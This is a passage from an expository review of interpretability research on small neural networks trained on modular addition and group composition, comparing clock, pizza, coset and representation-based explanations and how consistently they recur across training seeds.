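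Most units respond mainly to one frequency. Apart from the distance factor, which is the same for all units of that frequency, such a unit receives cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), where the phase φ differs from unit to unit. It adds to the logit of c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. He and colleagues found the same doubling in networks without attention. Summing over many units approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

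∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

We can see why this holds by measuring each phase from the point where the unit's input is largest. This shifts φ by w(a + b)/2 and the doubled output phase by w(a + b), the full angle required. The remaining integral is a constant.

Numerical integration estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, and here each hidden unit contributes one rectangle. The unit's phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width. As with the squaring units that He and colleagues analysed, the errors of single units largely cancel if the phases cover the circle well enough. Two seeds can therefore give every unit a different phase and still produce nearly the same sum, so it makes more sense to compare the groups of units that share a frequency than to match units one by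 one.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent. They also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights, without running the network on every input. This limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, but still below the 100 per cent at which it would have been useless.

They then checked their account on 151 seeds, each with its own starting weights and training split. In 100 of these networks, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, leaving aside units dominated by a constant term. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. Across the 100 networks, the rectangle account was accurate to within 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies learned. The phases were less regular, and only 54 of the 100 networks passed a test for roughly even spacing.

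Most of the 151 networks used three to five frequencies. Across all the networks, the frequencies were spread roughly evenly over the possible values, with no obvious bias toward particular ones, at least for this architecture and prime. Nanda and colleagues had too few networks to establish this.

One result did not fit the pizza account. The clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance of the main network's logits, while the pizza formula explained only 86 per cent. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weak second frequency in most units, twice the main one. Its contribution is proportional to

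−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which supports the correct answer when a and b lie nearly opposite each other and counts against it when they are close together. It thus compensates for the weakness of the pizza.

As an example, the table gives the correct answer's score for pairs that add up to 9 modulo 13. The main frequency is 1, and the second contribution has a strength of 0.424, which removes most of the variation.

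| Pair | 11 + 11 | 5 + 4 | 10 + 12 | 3 + 6 | 0 + 9 | 2 + 7 | 1 + 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1 | 0.971 | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.568 | 0.355 | 0.121 |
| Pizza with second frequency | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.672 | 0.533 |

The correction makes the scores nearly equal, as in a clock, but the network still averages its inputs. So a good fit to the clock formula does not prove that a network multiplies its inputs.

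Zhong and colleagues had found the same doubled frequencies in Model A, but removing them lowered its accuracy only to 99.7 per cent. These findings are compatible because accuracy depends only on which score is highest. Zhong and colleagues also used stronger weight decay than Yip and colleagues (2 versus 0.01), and they suspect that weight decay reduces the role of the doubled frequencies during training.

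### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues describe these circuits by the set of numbers each unit responds to. In addition modulo 12, a unit that computes cos(2π × 3a/12) gets 1 for a = 0, 4 and 8, 0 for odd a, and −1 for a = 2, 6 and 10. After ReLU, it is active only on the coset {0, 4, 8}.

A prime modulus has no useful cosets, since the only ones are single numbers and the whole group. For a unit with frequency 5 modulo 13, the step size d is the number for which 5d leaves remainder 1 when divided by 13, so d = 8. Adding 8 to a number turns the unit's angle by 1/13 of a circle. Starting from 0, the steps forward lead to 8, 3 and 11, and the steps back lead to 5, 10 and 2. The unit's cosine is 1 at 0, then 0.885, 0.568 and 0.121 after one, two and three steps in either direction, and negative at all other numbers. The cosine is therefore similar at 0, 8 and 5, even though these numbers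 are far apart in ordinary counting.

An approximate coset around c is the set of numbers that can be reached from c by up to a chosen number of steps forward and a chosen number back:

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}.

Exact cosets are a special case of approximate cosets that occurs when the frequency and the modulus share a factor. Numbers in the same exact coset then count as zero steps apart, and d is the step size between cosets.

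The Chinese Remainder Theorem explains how cosets can identify an answer. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 12 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 and remainder 2 on division by 4. The first condition narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second narrows it to 2, 6 or 10, so the answer is 10.

Network A can do something similar for 5 + 4 modulo 13. At frequency 1, the numbers within two steps of the answer are 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. At frequency 5, they are 1, 4, 6, 9 and 12. Only 9 is in both sets. Within three steps, the sets also share 6, 7, 11 and 12, which are the four wrong answers with the highest scores in network A. McCracken and colleagues call this procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The network adds up graded scores rather than literally intersecting sets, and the answer that is close at every frequency gets the highest total.

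The analogy is imperfect because additional remainders supply missing information, while additional frequencies only widen the margin of an answer that already ranks first with one frequency.

### Why a logarithmic number of frequencies is enough

McCracken and colleagues argue that a network needs only O(log n) frequencies for a reasonable margin, where n is the modulus. If the frequencies are random, the chance that a particular wrong answer scores well on all of them falls exponentially with their number. There are n − 1 wrong answers, so O(log n) frequencies are enough to make it unlikely that any one of them scores close to the correct answer.

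Their theorem assumes m random frequencies of equal amplitude. With probability at least ρ, the margin exceeds δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 1/2 and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n. When n = 113, five frequencies are enough for an even chance of a margin above 0.78. The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found have a margin of 2.41 at amplitude 1.

The proof is partly heuristic, as acknowledged in its appendix. It replaces 1 − cos x, the amount by which a wrong answer falls short at one frequency, with x²/2, which is never smaller, so the formula can overstate the margin. The theorem shows that this many frequencies are enough, but not that a network must learn so many.

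The experiments support the predicted growth. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers on moduli up to 4,013 and networks without attention on moduli up to 4,999, and logarithmic curves fitted the number of learned frequencies very closely. However, networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, but no trainable embedding, learned about n/2 frequencies, nearly all that exist. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number so sharply.

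### Testing the claim of one algorithm

The claim of a shared algorithm rests mainly on what McCracken and colleagues call the simple neuron model. In this model, the input to a first-layer unit's ReLU is a cosine in a plus a cosine in b, both at the same frequency. They tested it on transformers with constant and ordinary attention and on networks without attention, with one to four layers. For addition modulo 59, they trained 500 one-layer networks for each combination of three architectures and four widths. They also trained ten seeds at every point of a large grid of learning rates and weight decays. When they replaced the units' inputs with fitted cosines, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over much of the grid.

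The later layers were less uniform. In networks without attention, sums of separate cosines in a and b still described the units, but in transformers many later units also needed a term in a + b. In a further 5,000 networks trained on addition modulo 66, all the architectures were biased towards frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, although the networks often learned only one such frequency alongside several others.

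The theorem about approximate cosets adds little to these fits. It states that a first-layer unit is active only on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. But the definition sets no limit on the number of steps, so for a prime modulus even the whole group qualifies. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal unit satisfies the theorem. A unit's activity is also not a reliable test of whether the answer belongs to its coset. For example, with frequency 5 modulo 13 and both phases at zero, the unit receives 1 − 0.355 = 0.645 for 0 + 6 and is active. But the answer 6 lies four steps from the unit's centre, where its output weight is negative, so the other units have to outweigh its contribution.

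In their follow-up, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped all the units of one frequency and studied the shape that the units' inputs trace over all pairs (a, b). If the simple neuron model holds and each unit has the same phase for a and for b, that shape is the disc of midpoints from the pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, it is a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the two angles separate. In one frequency group from each of the Model A and Model B networks published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation, so the original clock network also has a disc. Networks that concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding them have a torus.

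They also trained 703 networks with one hidden layer (703 of each of four architectures, according to the appendix) and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each unit most. In transformers with either kind of attention, these pairs lay mostly near a = b, as expected when the phases match. The distributions for the two kinds of transformer were 0.034 apart, on a measure where zero means identical, and each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the distribution for the concatenating networks. Deeper networks (100 seeds of each type) usually went from a disc to a circle in the later layers, with either kind of attention.

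Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the clock is theoretically plausible but "does not occur naturally in practice", which is too strong. Their theorem assumes that each unit's input is a function of a plus a function of b, and such a sum cannot contain the product that a clock needs. The theorem therefore rules out the clock by assumption, so their argument depends on how well the simple neuron model fits. Ordinary-attention transformers, however, do a small amount of clock-like computation. The paper's appendix describes first-layer units in these transformers that also contain a term in a + b, and it concludes that attention acts as a weak non-linearity.

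The older measures also still show a difference between the two kinds of transformer. The paper's table gives a distance of 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, labelled a very strong difference, and 0.208 for distance irrelevance, although the paper describes the two kinds as very close on all the older measures. The distributions clearly differ, but they overlap, so neither measure can classify every network. A shared disc also does not explain why only Model A failed at particular differences when Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle.

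### The level at which clock and pizza coincide

Clock and pizza are the same algorithm if we describe only the start and end of the computation at each frequency. The inputs are two angles, wa and wb, which together specify a point on a torus. The output is a point near the angle w(a + b) on a circle. The network then adds up the scores from several frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all their architectures approximate this map from torus to circle, through different intermediate shapes. This description still excludes some networks, such as one that stores its answers in a lookup table.

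McCracken and colleagues relate their result to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They place the solution that the networks share at the level of the problem, although the paper's title calls it an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues' claim was about the procedure. Both claims can be right, because the networks turn the same two angles into the same third angle but differ in how much they rely on multiplication or on averages and absolute values.

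The shared description cannot predict that a pizza network will be less confident about 1 + 8 than about 5 + 4, or which sums it will get wrong when only one circle is left. It does not specify whether attention or the hidden layer performs the non-linear computation, which matters to anyone who wants to alter one of them. It also leaves open how many units each frequency needs, a question McCracken and colleagues have not answered. Because it treats the frequencies as random, it supports weak but not strong universality.

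McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will also describe networks trained on other groups. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and for permutations they rely on the conclusion of Stander and colleagues that hidden units respond to cosets.

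## Fifty networks trained on permutations: the original universality claim

Chughtai and colleagues had already proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups, with modular addition as a special case. They first reverse-engineered one network trained on S5, then applied the same measurements to other seeds, a second architecture and six more groups to test whether all the networks work the same way.

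### Group composition via representations

The algorithm, which they call group composition via representations (GCR), needs a representation ρ that assigns a d × d matrix to each group element. To compute ab, a network takes three steps:

1. It converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies the two matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. It gives each candidate c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), which is the character χ(abc⁻¹).

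As in modular addition, only the second step is hard for a network. A lookup table can do the first step, and the third step is a weighted sum, because the trace of a product of two matrices is a sum of products of their entries.

We can prove that the correct answer gets the highest score by looking at the eigenvalues of ρ(g) for any group element g. Repeating g some number m of times gives the identity, so ρ(g)ᵐ = I. Every eigenvalue λ of ρ(g) therefore satisfies λᵐ = 1 and lies on the complex unit circle. The character is the sum of the d eigenvalues. None has a real part above 1, so the character, which is real, cannot exceed d. It equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1. In that case ρ(g) must be the identity matrix, because a matrix with ρ(g)ᵐ = I is always diagonalisable.

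With g = abc⁻¹, the correct answer therefore scores d, and no other candidate can match it if ρ is faithful.

In modular addition, these steps are the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. The matrices are rotations, multiplying them gives the two angle-sum identities, and the trace is twice the cosine used to score each candidate.

A network can also sum the characters of several irreps, just as the addition networks sum several frequencies. GCR therefore describes a family of circuits, one per irrep, and any set of them works if it distinguishes all the group's elements. The algorithm does not determine which set a network learns.

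### The main S5 network

The main network has 128 hidden units and no attention. For every pair (a, b) and every candidate c, Chughtai and colleagues compared the candidate's logit with each irrep's character. They call the cosine similarity over all 1,728,000 combinations "logit similarity". It was 0.509 for the sign irrep, 0.767 for the standard irrep, and zero for the other four. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the squares of these similarities add up, and the two characters explain 84.8 per cent of the variance of the logits. When the researchers replaced the logits with this two-character approximation, the test loss fell by 70 per cent.

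The weights show a similar pattern. The sign accounts for about 7 per cent of each embedding and the standard irrep for 93 per cent. Together they span 17 of the 120 possible directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrices. Of the 128 hidden units, 7 respond only to the sign, 119 respond only to the standard irrep, and 2 are always off.

The sign circuit is small enough to read directly from the weights. Let s be the sign of a and t the sign of b, each either 1 or −1. Four kinds of unit are enough to multiply them:

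ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

For example, if both permutations are even, the first term is 2 and the others are zero. Chughtai and colleagues often found exactly four sign units in a network, while Stander and colleagues found at least two in every network they trained.

Each of these units also carries information that the circuit does not need. ReLU(s + t) equals (1 + s + t + st)/2, so s, t and their product each contribute a third of its variance. Chughtai and colleagues measured exactly these shares in the sign units. In the standard units, ρ(a) accounts for 39.6 per cent of the variance, ρ(b) 37.1 per cent and the product ρ(ab) 11.3 per cent. None of the three explains the remaining 12.1 per cent, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of multiplying matrices with a single layer of ReLU units.

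A share of 11 per cent is small for units whose job is supposed to be matrix multiplication. But it is about a hundred times what random activity would give, because the product takes up only 16 of 14,400 possible directions. The network also depends on it, as the researchers showed by removing parts of the computation:

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Remove the sign of ab from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
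| Remove the standard matrices of ab from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |
| Keep only the part of the output weights outside the 17 directions | 4.80 |

Guessing uniformly among the 120 possible answers gives a loss of 4.79. Removing the terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the hidden layer left the loss unchanged, and replacing the units' activity with the exact entries of ρ(ab) lowered it by 70 per cent.

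The removals show that the network's answers depend on the standard matrix of ab, and that the rest of the standard units' activity hardly matters. They are weaker evidence about how the units obtain that matrix. Its entries record which object ends up in which place, so a circuit that detected those facts one by one would pass the same tests. Stander and colleagues later argued that the network contains such a circuit.

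### Seven groups and two architectures

Chughtai and colleagues then trained two architectures on each of seven groups, with four seeds per combination, for 56 networks in all. Besides S5, the groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of six objects (S6), and the even permutations of five objects (A5). The table gives the number of non-trivial irreps each group has and the number the networks used.

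| Group | Irreps available | Used without attention | Used by transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 56 | 10 to 15 | 3 to 4 |
| Addition modulo 118 | 59 | 11 to 12 | 3 to 5 |
| 59-sided polygon | 30 | 9 to 12 | 3 to 5 |
| 61-sided polygon | 31 | 11 to 15 | 3 to 9 |
| S5 | 6 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| S6 | 10 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| A5 | 4 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 3 |

In all 56 networks, the irreps that the network used explained at least 90 per cent of the variance in its embeddings. Deleting those irreps' product terms from the hidden layer raised the training loss above that of uniform guessing in every network. This is good evidence that the networks rely on a few irreps, whatever the group.

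The evidence that these irreps fully explain the networks is weaker. When the researchers kept only the product terms, the loss stayed very low in the permutation networks but rose in most of the modular-addition networks. In one transformer trained on addition modulo 118, the loss rose from 0.00000016 to 1.01, so the network must also use something the description leaves out.

The characters explain more than 92 per cent of the variance in the logits of every modular-addition network, but between 25 and 85 per cent in the other groups. The main S5 network is at the top of that range. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to ReLU units, which can only approximate a matrix product and leave other terms in the logits. This is plausible, but a different mechanism could also leave a shortfall.

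The learned representations varied most clearly across seeds in modular addition. The four transformers trained on addition modulo 113 used the frequencies {16, 30, 56}, {43, 49, 52, 53}, {19, 25, 33, 56} and {11, 12, 18}, and only 56 appears in more than one set. In S5, two transformers combined the sign with the standard irrep, and the other two combined the sign with the standard irrep times the sign. But in S6, all four transformers relied on the same five-dimensional irrep, and three of them also used the sign.

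A small independent replication agrees with the results for addition. In *A short replication of Bilal Chughtai's paper "A Toy Model of Universality"*, mapreader4 (2024) trained four networks without attention on addition modulo 113. The logits and embeddings again matched GCR, and the networks used different numbers of frequencies, with little overlap between their sets. mapreader4 did not examine the hidden layer or remove any components, so the replication supports the claim about frequencies more than the claim about the algorithm.

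### Counting frequencies twice

Transformers used fewer irreps than the networks without attention, although they have more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues treat this as further evidence against the strongest forms of universality. Their lists of frequencies suggest that part of the gap comes from how they counted irreps.

One network trained on addition modulo 118 used the frequencies 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, followed by 2, 20, 24, 28, 44 and 56. Doubling the first six gives the last six. (Twice 31 is 62, which counts as 56 because k and 118 − k are the same frequency.) The four networks without attention trained on addition modulo 113 used 49 frequencies in total, and 27 of these were twice another frequency in the same network. Random choices would produce about 10 such doubles. The transformers trained on the same task had none.

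A ReLU unit driven by one frequency also produces multiples of that frequency, and Yip and colleagues found a weak doubled frequency in most of the units they studied. An irrep counts if its logit similarity is above 0.005, which corresponds to 0.0025 per cent of the variance of the logits, and this threshold is low enough to include such multiples. Excluding every frequency that is twice another leaves the four networks with 4, 5, 8 and 5 frequencies, much closer to the transformers' 3 or 4. This probably removes a few frequencies that the networks use independently, but a range of 10 to 15 still overstates how many separate circuits they contain.

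The main finding holds despite the doubled frequencies, because the remaining frequencies still differ from seed to seed. But the doubling makes a raw count of irreps a poor basis for comparing architectures.

### Fifty seeds on S5

To better estimate how often each irrep appears, Chughtai and colleagues trained the attention-free S5 network with 50 seeds. The sign and the standard irrep were the most common. The two five-dimensional irreps and the standard irrep times the sign appeared less often, all three at about the same rate. No network learned the six-dimensional irrep. Networks usually learned two irreps, typically the sign and the standard irrep, but some learned more.

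None of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional irrep, so we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of such networks do. The irrep is also missing from the eight S5 networks in the four-seed comparison, although an appendix to the paper suggests that studying many networks revealed all six possible circuits.

S5 networks often learned five-dimensional irreps, and they preferred the standard irrep to its product with the sign. The researchers had expected neither result. They thought networks would prefer simpler, meaning lower-dimensional, irreps. An S5 network would then need nothing larger than a four-dimensional irrep, the smallest faithful kind, and would choose arbitrarily between the standard irrep and its product with the sign, since both have four dimensions.

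That preference surprised Chughtai and colleagues, because the product with the sign performs better for the same total size of weights. The characters below show why. Each row describes how a candidate c differs from the correct answer ab, and each entry is the score c receives.

| Difference between ab and c | Candidates | Sign | Standard | Standard times sign | Five-dim. (first) | Five-dim. (second) | Six-dim. |
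|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| One swap | 10 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cycle of four | 30 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Margin | | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

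All six characters have the same average square over the group, so the margins compare scores of equal overall size. Under the standard irrep, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the ten permutations one swap away from the correct one, and multiplying by the sign changes their score from 2 to −2.

A network that has already learned the sign can get the same benefit with the standard irrep. Adding the sign character to the standard one, at half its strength or more, lowers the scores of wrong answers one swap away from the correct one and raises the margin from 2 to 3. Adding it to the standard irrep times the sign doesn't raise the margin, because the highest-scoring wrong answers differ from the correct one by a cycle of three and so have the same sign. In networks with a sign circuit, the two four-dimensional irreps are tied at 3. This may explain why the expected advantage did not show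 up, but not why the standard irrep came out ahead.

We can check this reasoning against the main network, where the sign is about two thirds as strong as the standard character. If the network's logits had exactly this form and produced its actual test loss, deleting the sign would raise the loss to about 0.0002. The measured value was 0.0006, the same order of magnitude.

Margin alone also predicts poorly which irreps networks learn. The six-dimensional irrep never survived, although it has the largest margin and starts with the largest share of the random embedding, about 30 per cent on average compared with less than 1 per cent for the sign. Chughtai and colleagues see a loose statistical tendency towards smaller irreps in the 50 runs and think a better measure of complexity might explain it. Such a measure would have to include how much weight a network needs to compute each irrep, which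 neither dimension nor margin captures.

### The order of learning

In the main network, the sign irrep appeared after about 250 passes through the data, while the network was still memorising the training pairs. The standard irrep appeared after about 50,000. Test loss dropped between 87,000 and 120,000 passes, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The sign irrep is easy to learn but cannot solve the task alone, so learning it early did not lead to early generalisation.

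An irrep learned late in training can produce a second round of grokking. In an S5 network with another seed, the test loss fell with the standard irrep already learned, then levelled off. Around pass 100,000, the network learned a five-dimensional irrep and the loss fell again.

Across the 50 seeds, the sign consistently came first. This held for the eight S5 networks in the four-seed comparison too, but it is not a general rule that smaller irreps come first. One network trained on the 61-sided polygon learned six two-dimensional irreps before the one-dimensional sign, and one A5 network began with a five-dimensional irrep and learned a three-dimensional one afterwards. Two S6 networks had four irreps in common, all five-dimensional, and learned them in different orders. (The longer lists in the paper often end in numerical order, so their last entries may not show when the network learned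 them.)

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that simpler networks, with two layers and vanishingly small starting weights, learn one irrep at a time. How strongly each irrep is present in the encoding of the inputs determines the order. One-hot inputs contain every frequency equally strongly, so for addition modulo a prime this rule gives a tie that something else has to break. The different orders that Chughtai and colleagues observed fit this result, but the proof does not cover their networks, which use ReLU and ordinary starting weights.

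### From the counts to weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues cite the steps of GCR that all the networks share as evidence for weak universality, and the differences in which irreps the networks use, how many they use and when they learn them as evidence against strong universality.

S5 provides better evidence for the second part than modular addition does. Two addition networks may differ only in how the numbers are labelled, like networks A and B. In S5, no relabelling of the elements that preserves the group structure can turn the standard irrep into its product with the sign, because all such relabellings leave the characters unchanged. If one network learns the first irrep and another learns the second, their features therefore differ by more than a relabelling.

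The paper's abstract goes further and calls the circuits and their order "arbitrary". That is too strong for S5, where the choice is random but far from uniform. Nearly every network learned the sign irrep early, most learned the standard irrep and none learned the six-dimensional one. The first part of the argument also depends on whether GCR correctly describes what the networks share, and much of the evidence for GCR concerns which irreps are present, not how the network multiplies them.

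Chughtai and colleagues conclude that researchers should study many networks before claiming to understand a behaviour. They still hope for a "periodic table" of universal features in realistic tasks, with each network using some of the entries. They suggest starting with MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained from different seeds.

Mathematicians had completed the table for S5 long before anyone trained a network, but researchers would have to build one for language from the networks themselves, and they could easily miss rare entries. A feature that appears in one network out of twenty would be absent from all four runs in a set of four about 81 per cent of the time, and from all 50 in a set of 50 about 8 per cent.

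The experiments also do not establish whether the networks differ because of their starting weights or their training data. Chughtai and colleagues remark that networks differ even with identical training data, which suggests that the starting weights are responsible. But they do not specify in their description of the training whether each seed also drew a new 40 per cent of the pairs, and they report no comparison that varies one while holding the other fixed. In the replication by mapreader4, both changed together. A clean test would combine several sets of starting weights with several training sets and measure how much of the variation is due to each.

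The counts also don't show that the networks had settled on their final irreps. All the runs stopped after a fixed number of passes, 250,000 in the main set-up. In further S5 runs with 32 to 256 hidden units, the width had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. But some of the smaller networks dropped the sign representation late in training and used the space for a larger irrep, so an earlier count would have included the sign representation for those networks.

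Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the starting weights may contain "lottery tickets", small parts of the random network that happen to be well suited to learning a particular irrep. If so, researchers could predict before training which irreps a network will learn.

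## Combining the two explanations and testing the result

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks trained on S5 multiply matrices, whereas Stander and colleagues concluded that groups of hidden units detect which coset the product lies in, and that several such facts together identify the answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure in the weights that both teams had overlooked and that fits the observations of both. They then trained 100 networks from different starting weights. For about half of them, this structure was enough to prove that the network gives correct answers.

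### Vectors that permutations only shuffle

The five coordinate vectors of five-dimensional space are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Subtracting 0.2 from every entry turns the first into (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The entries of each new vector add up to zero, so all five lie in the four-dimensional space on which the standard irrep of S5 acts. They have the same length, and any two meet at the same angle, about 104 degrees. They are the corners of the four-dimensional counterpart of a regular tetrahedron.

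A permutation that moves object 1 to place 3 turns the first vector into the third. The matrices of the standard irrep therefore only shuffle these five vectors. Wu and colleagues use the term rho-set for any finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute among themselves. They recovered rho-sets directly from trained weights, finding a tetrahedron in networks trained on S4 and an icosahedron, which has 12 corners, in networks trained on A5.

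### The circuit

Wu and colleagues write x and y for the two inputs and z for a candidate answer, which leaves a and b free for vectors. Each hidden unit adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight that depends on z. Up to scaling, these three numbers are:

- from x: b · ρ(x)a
- from y: −a · ρ(y)b′
- for z: −b · ρ(z)b′

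Here b and b′ are vectors from the rho-set, and a is a "projection vector" that all units in the circuit share. The circuit has one unit for every pair (b, b′), or several units that together have the same strength for every pair. Its score for z is

−Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′),

where the sum runs over all pairs.

For the five vectors of S5, the vector a in this formula is a list of five numbers, one for each place, that add up to zero. The permutation y acts first and moves object j to an intermediate place. Then x fills place i from an intermediate place, which may be a different one. The unit for i and j takes the number at the place x draws from and subtracts the number at the place y moved j to. If the two places are the same, the product xy puts object j in place i, and the unit receives zero. Its output weight is −0.8 for candidates that put object j in place i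 and 0.2 for all others, so an active unit counts against that placement.

Each candidate answer specifies five placements, and activity in the five matching units lowers its score. All five units are inactive for the correct answer. For a wrong answer, they compare the list a with a shuffled copy of itself. If the five numbers in a are all different, shuffling them must raise the number in at least one place, so at least one unit is active and the wrong answer scores lower than the correct one. With a = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), the correct answer scores 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 3.

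The general formula leads to the same conclusion through a change of variables. Write b as ρ(x)u and b′ as ρ(y⁻¹)u′. Because the matrices only shuffle the rho-set, u and u′ run through the same vectors as b and b′. The matrices also preserve dot products, so b · ρ(x)a becomes u · a, and a · ρ(y)b′ becomes a · u′. The output weight becomes −u · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)u′, and the score is

−Σ (u · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)u′) × ReLU(a · u − a · u′).

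The inputs now appear only in x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. The margin is therefore the same for every pair of inputs, unlike in the pizza circuit, where it shrinks when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other.

Wu and colleagues prove that the correct answer scores highest for the standard irrep and others like it, as long as no two numbers in a are equal, which would produce a tie. For the remaining irreps, they give only the heuristic reason that the terms with u = u′ are always zero, and at the identity those terms would have lowered the score most.

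The sign irrep has a smaller circuit. If s and t are the signs of x and y, then 1 − |s − t| equals st, so two units and an output bias are enough to compute it. The four-unit version that Chughtai and colleagues often found computes st without the bias.

### What the two earlier accounts had found

Both earlier accounts describe single units correctly. Chughtai and colleagues observed that a unit's weights are combinations of the entries of one irrep's matrices, and the formulas above have that form. Stander and colleagues observed that a unit's weights are nearly constant on cosets. The formulas also explain this, because every permutation that leaves b in place gives the same ρ(g)b. For the first of the five vectors, these permutations are the 24 that do not move object 1.

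Neither observation implies the other. The character of the standard irrep is a combination of matrix entries, but it is not constant on cosets. The function that equals 1 when card 4 is in last place and 0 otherwise is constant on cosets, but it mixes the standard irrep with the trivial one. Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties must have the form a · ρ(g)b, with b in a rho-set. Their description therefore adds nothing to the two older ones combined for any single list of weights, but it also explains how a unit's three lists of weights are related and how the computation is divided among the units.

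Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU step as a black box and did not explain how it multiplies matrices. The coset account requires a unit's two inputs to cancel when the product lies in a particular coset, but many choices of weights satisfy this. With some of them, the inputs would also nearly cancel for other products, and the network would fail. The account also leaves the output weights largely undetermined and omits the bias, which Wu and colleagues found to be large.

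The five-vector circuit also reproduces a measurement that Chughtai and colleagues could only partly explain. They split the variance of the standard units in their main S5 network by source. The right-hand column gives the corresponding shares for an exact five-vector circuit with a = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2).

| Source of variance | Measured (%) | Five-vector circuit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix of the left input | 39.6 | 38.8 |
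| Matrix of the right input | 37.1 | 38.8 |
| Matrix of the product | 11.3 | 11.8 |
| None of these | 12.1 | 10.6 |

The agreement is close, and imperfect multiplication is no longer needed to explain the last row, since an exact circuit shows the same effect.

The logits of that network fit less well. In a single five-vector circuit, the standard character explains 53 per cent of the variance of the scores when a is evenly spaced, and at most about 57 per cent for any choice of a. In the main network, it explained about 79 per cent of the variance that the sign character left unexplained. The network therefore cannot consist of a sign circuit and one exact five-vector circuit. Several circuits with different projection vectors would come closer to the observed figure, because their departures from the character partly cancel.

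Rho-sets also help explain why some irreps are more common than others. A full circuit needs a unit for every pair of vectors, so its size grows with the square of the number of vectors in the rho-set. The standard irrep's rho-set has five vectors. The standard irrep times the sign has the same dimension, but odd permutations reverse its vectors, so its rho-set also needs the opposite of each one. This doubles the number of vectors and makes the full circuit about four times as large. The networks in both studies had 128 hidden units.

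| Irrep of S5 | Smallest rho-set | Units for a full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 2 |
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| Five-dimensional (second) | 6 | 36 |
| Five-dimensional (first) | 10 | 100 |
| Standard times sign | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

(One table in the paper gives 12 vectors for the first five-dimensional irrep. But 12 is the number of permutations that fix each vector, and 120 divided by 12 is 10.)

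Wu and colleagues write that this ordering matches how often Chughtai and colleagues found each irrep across their 50 seeds. It explains the extremes, since the two most common irreps have the smallest rho-sets and the one that never appeared has the largest. It explains the middle of the table less well, because the other three irreps appeared at about the same rate, although one needs only about a third as many units as the other two.

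### How two seeds with the same irrep can differ

Even a complete theory of the circuit would not predict which irreps a network will learn from a given seed. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that researchers still have to train a network to discover which irreps it learns. Knowing the irrep also does not determine the circuit. A network could build the standard irrep on the five vectors with one seed and on a larger rho-set, such as the ten pairwise sums of those vectors, with another. A network can also contain several circuits for one irrep, or several units for each pair of vectors.

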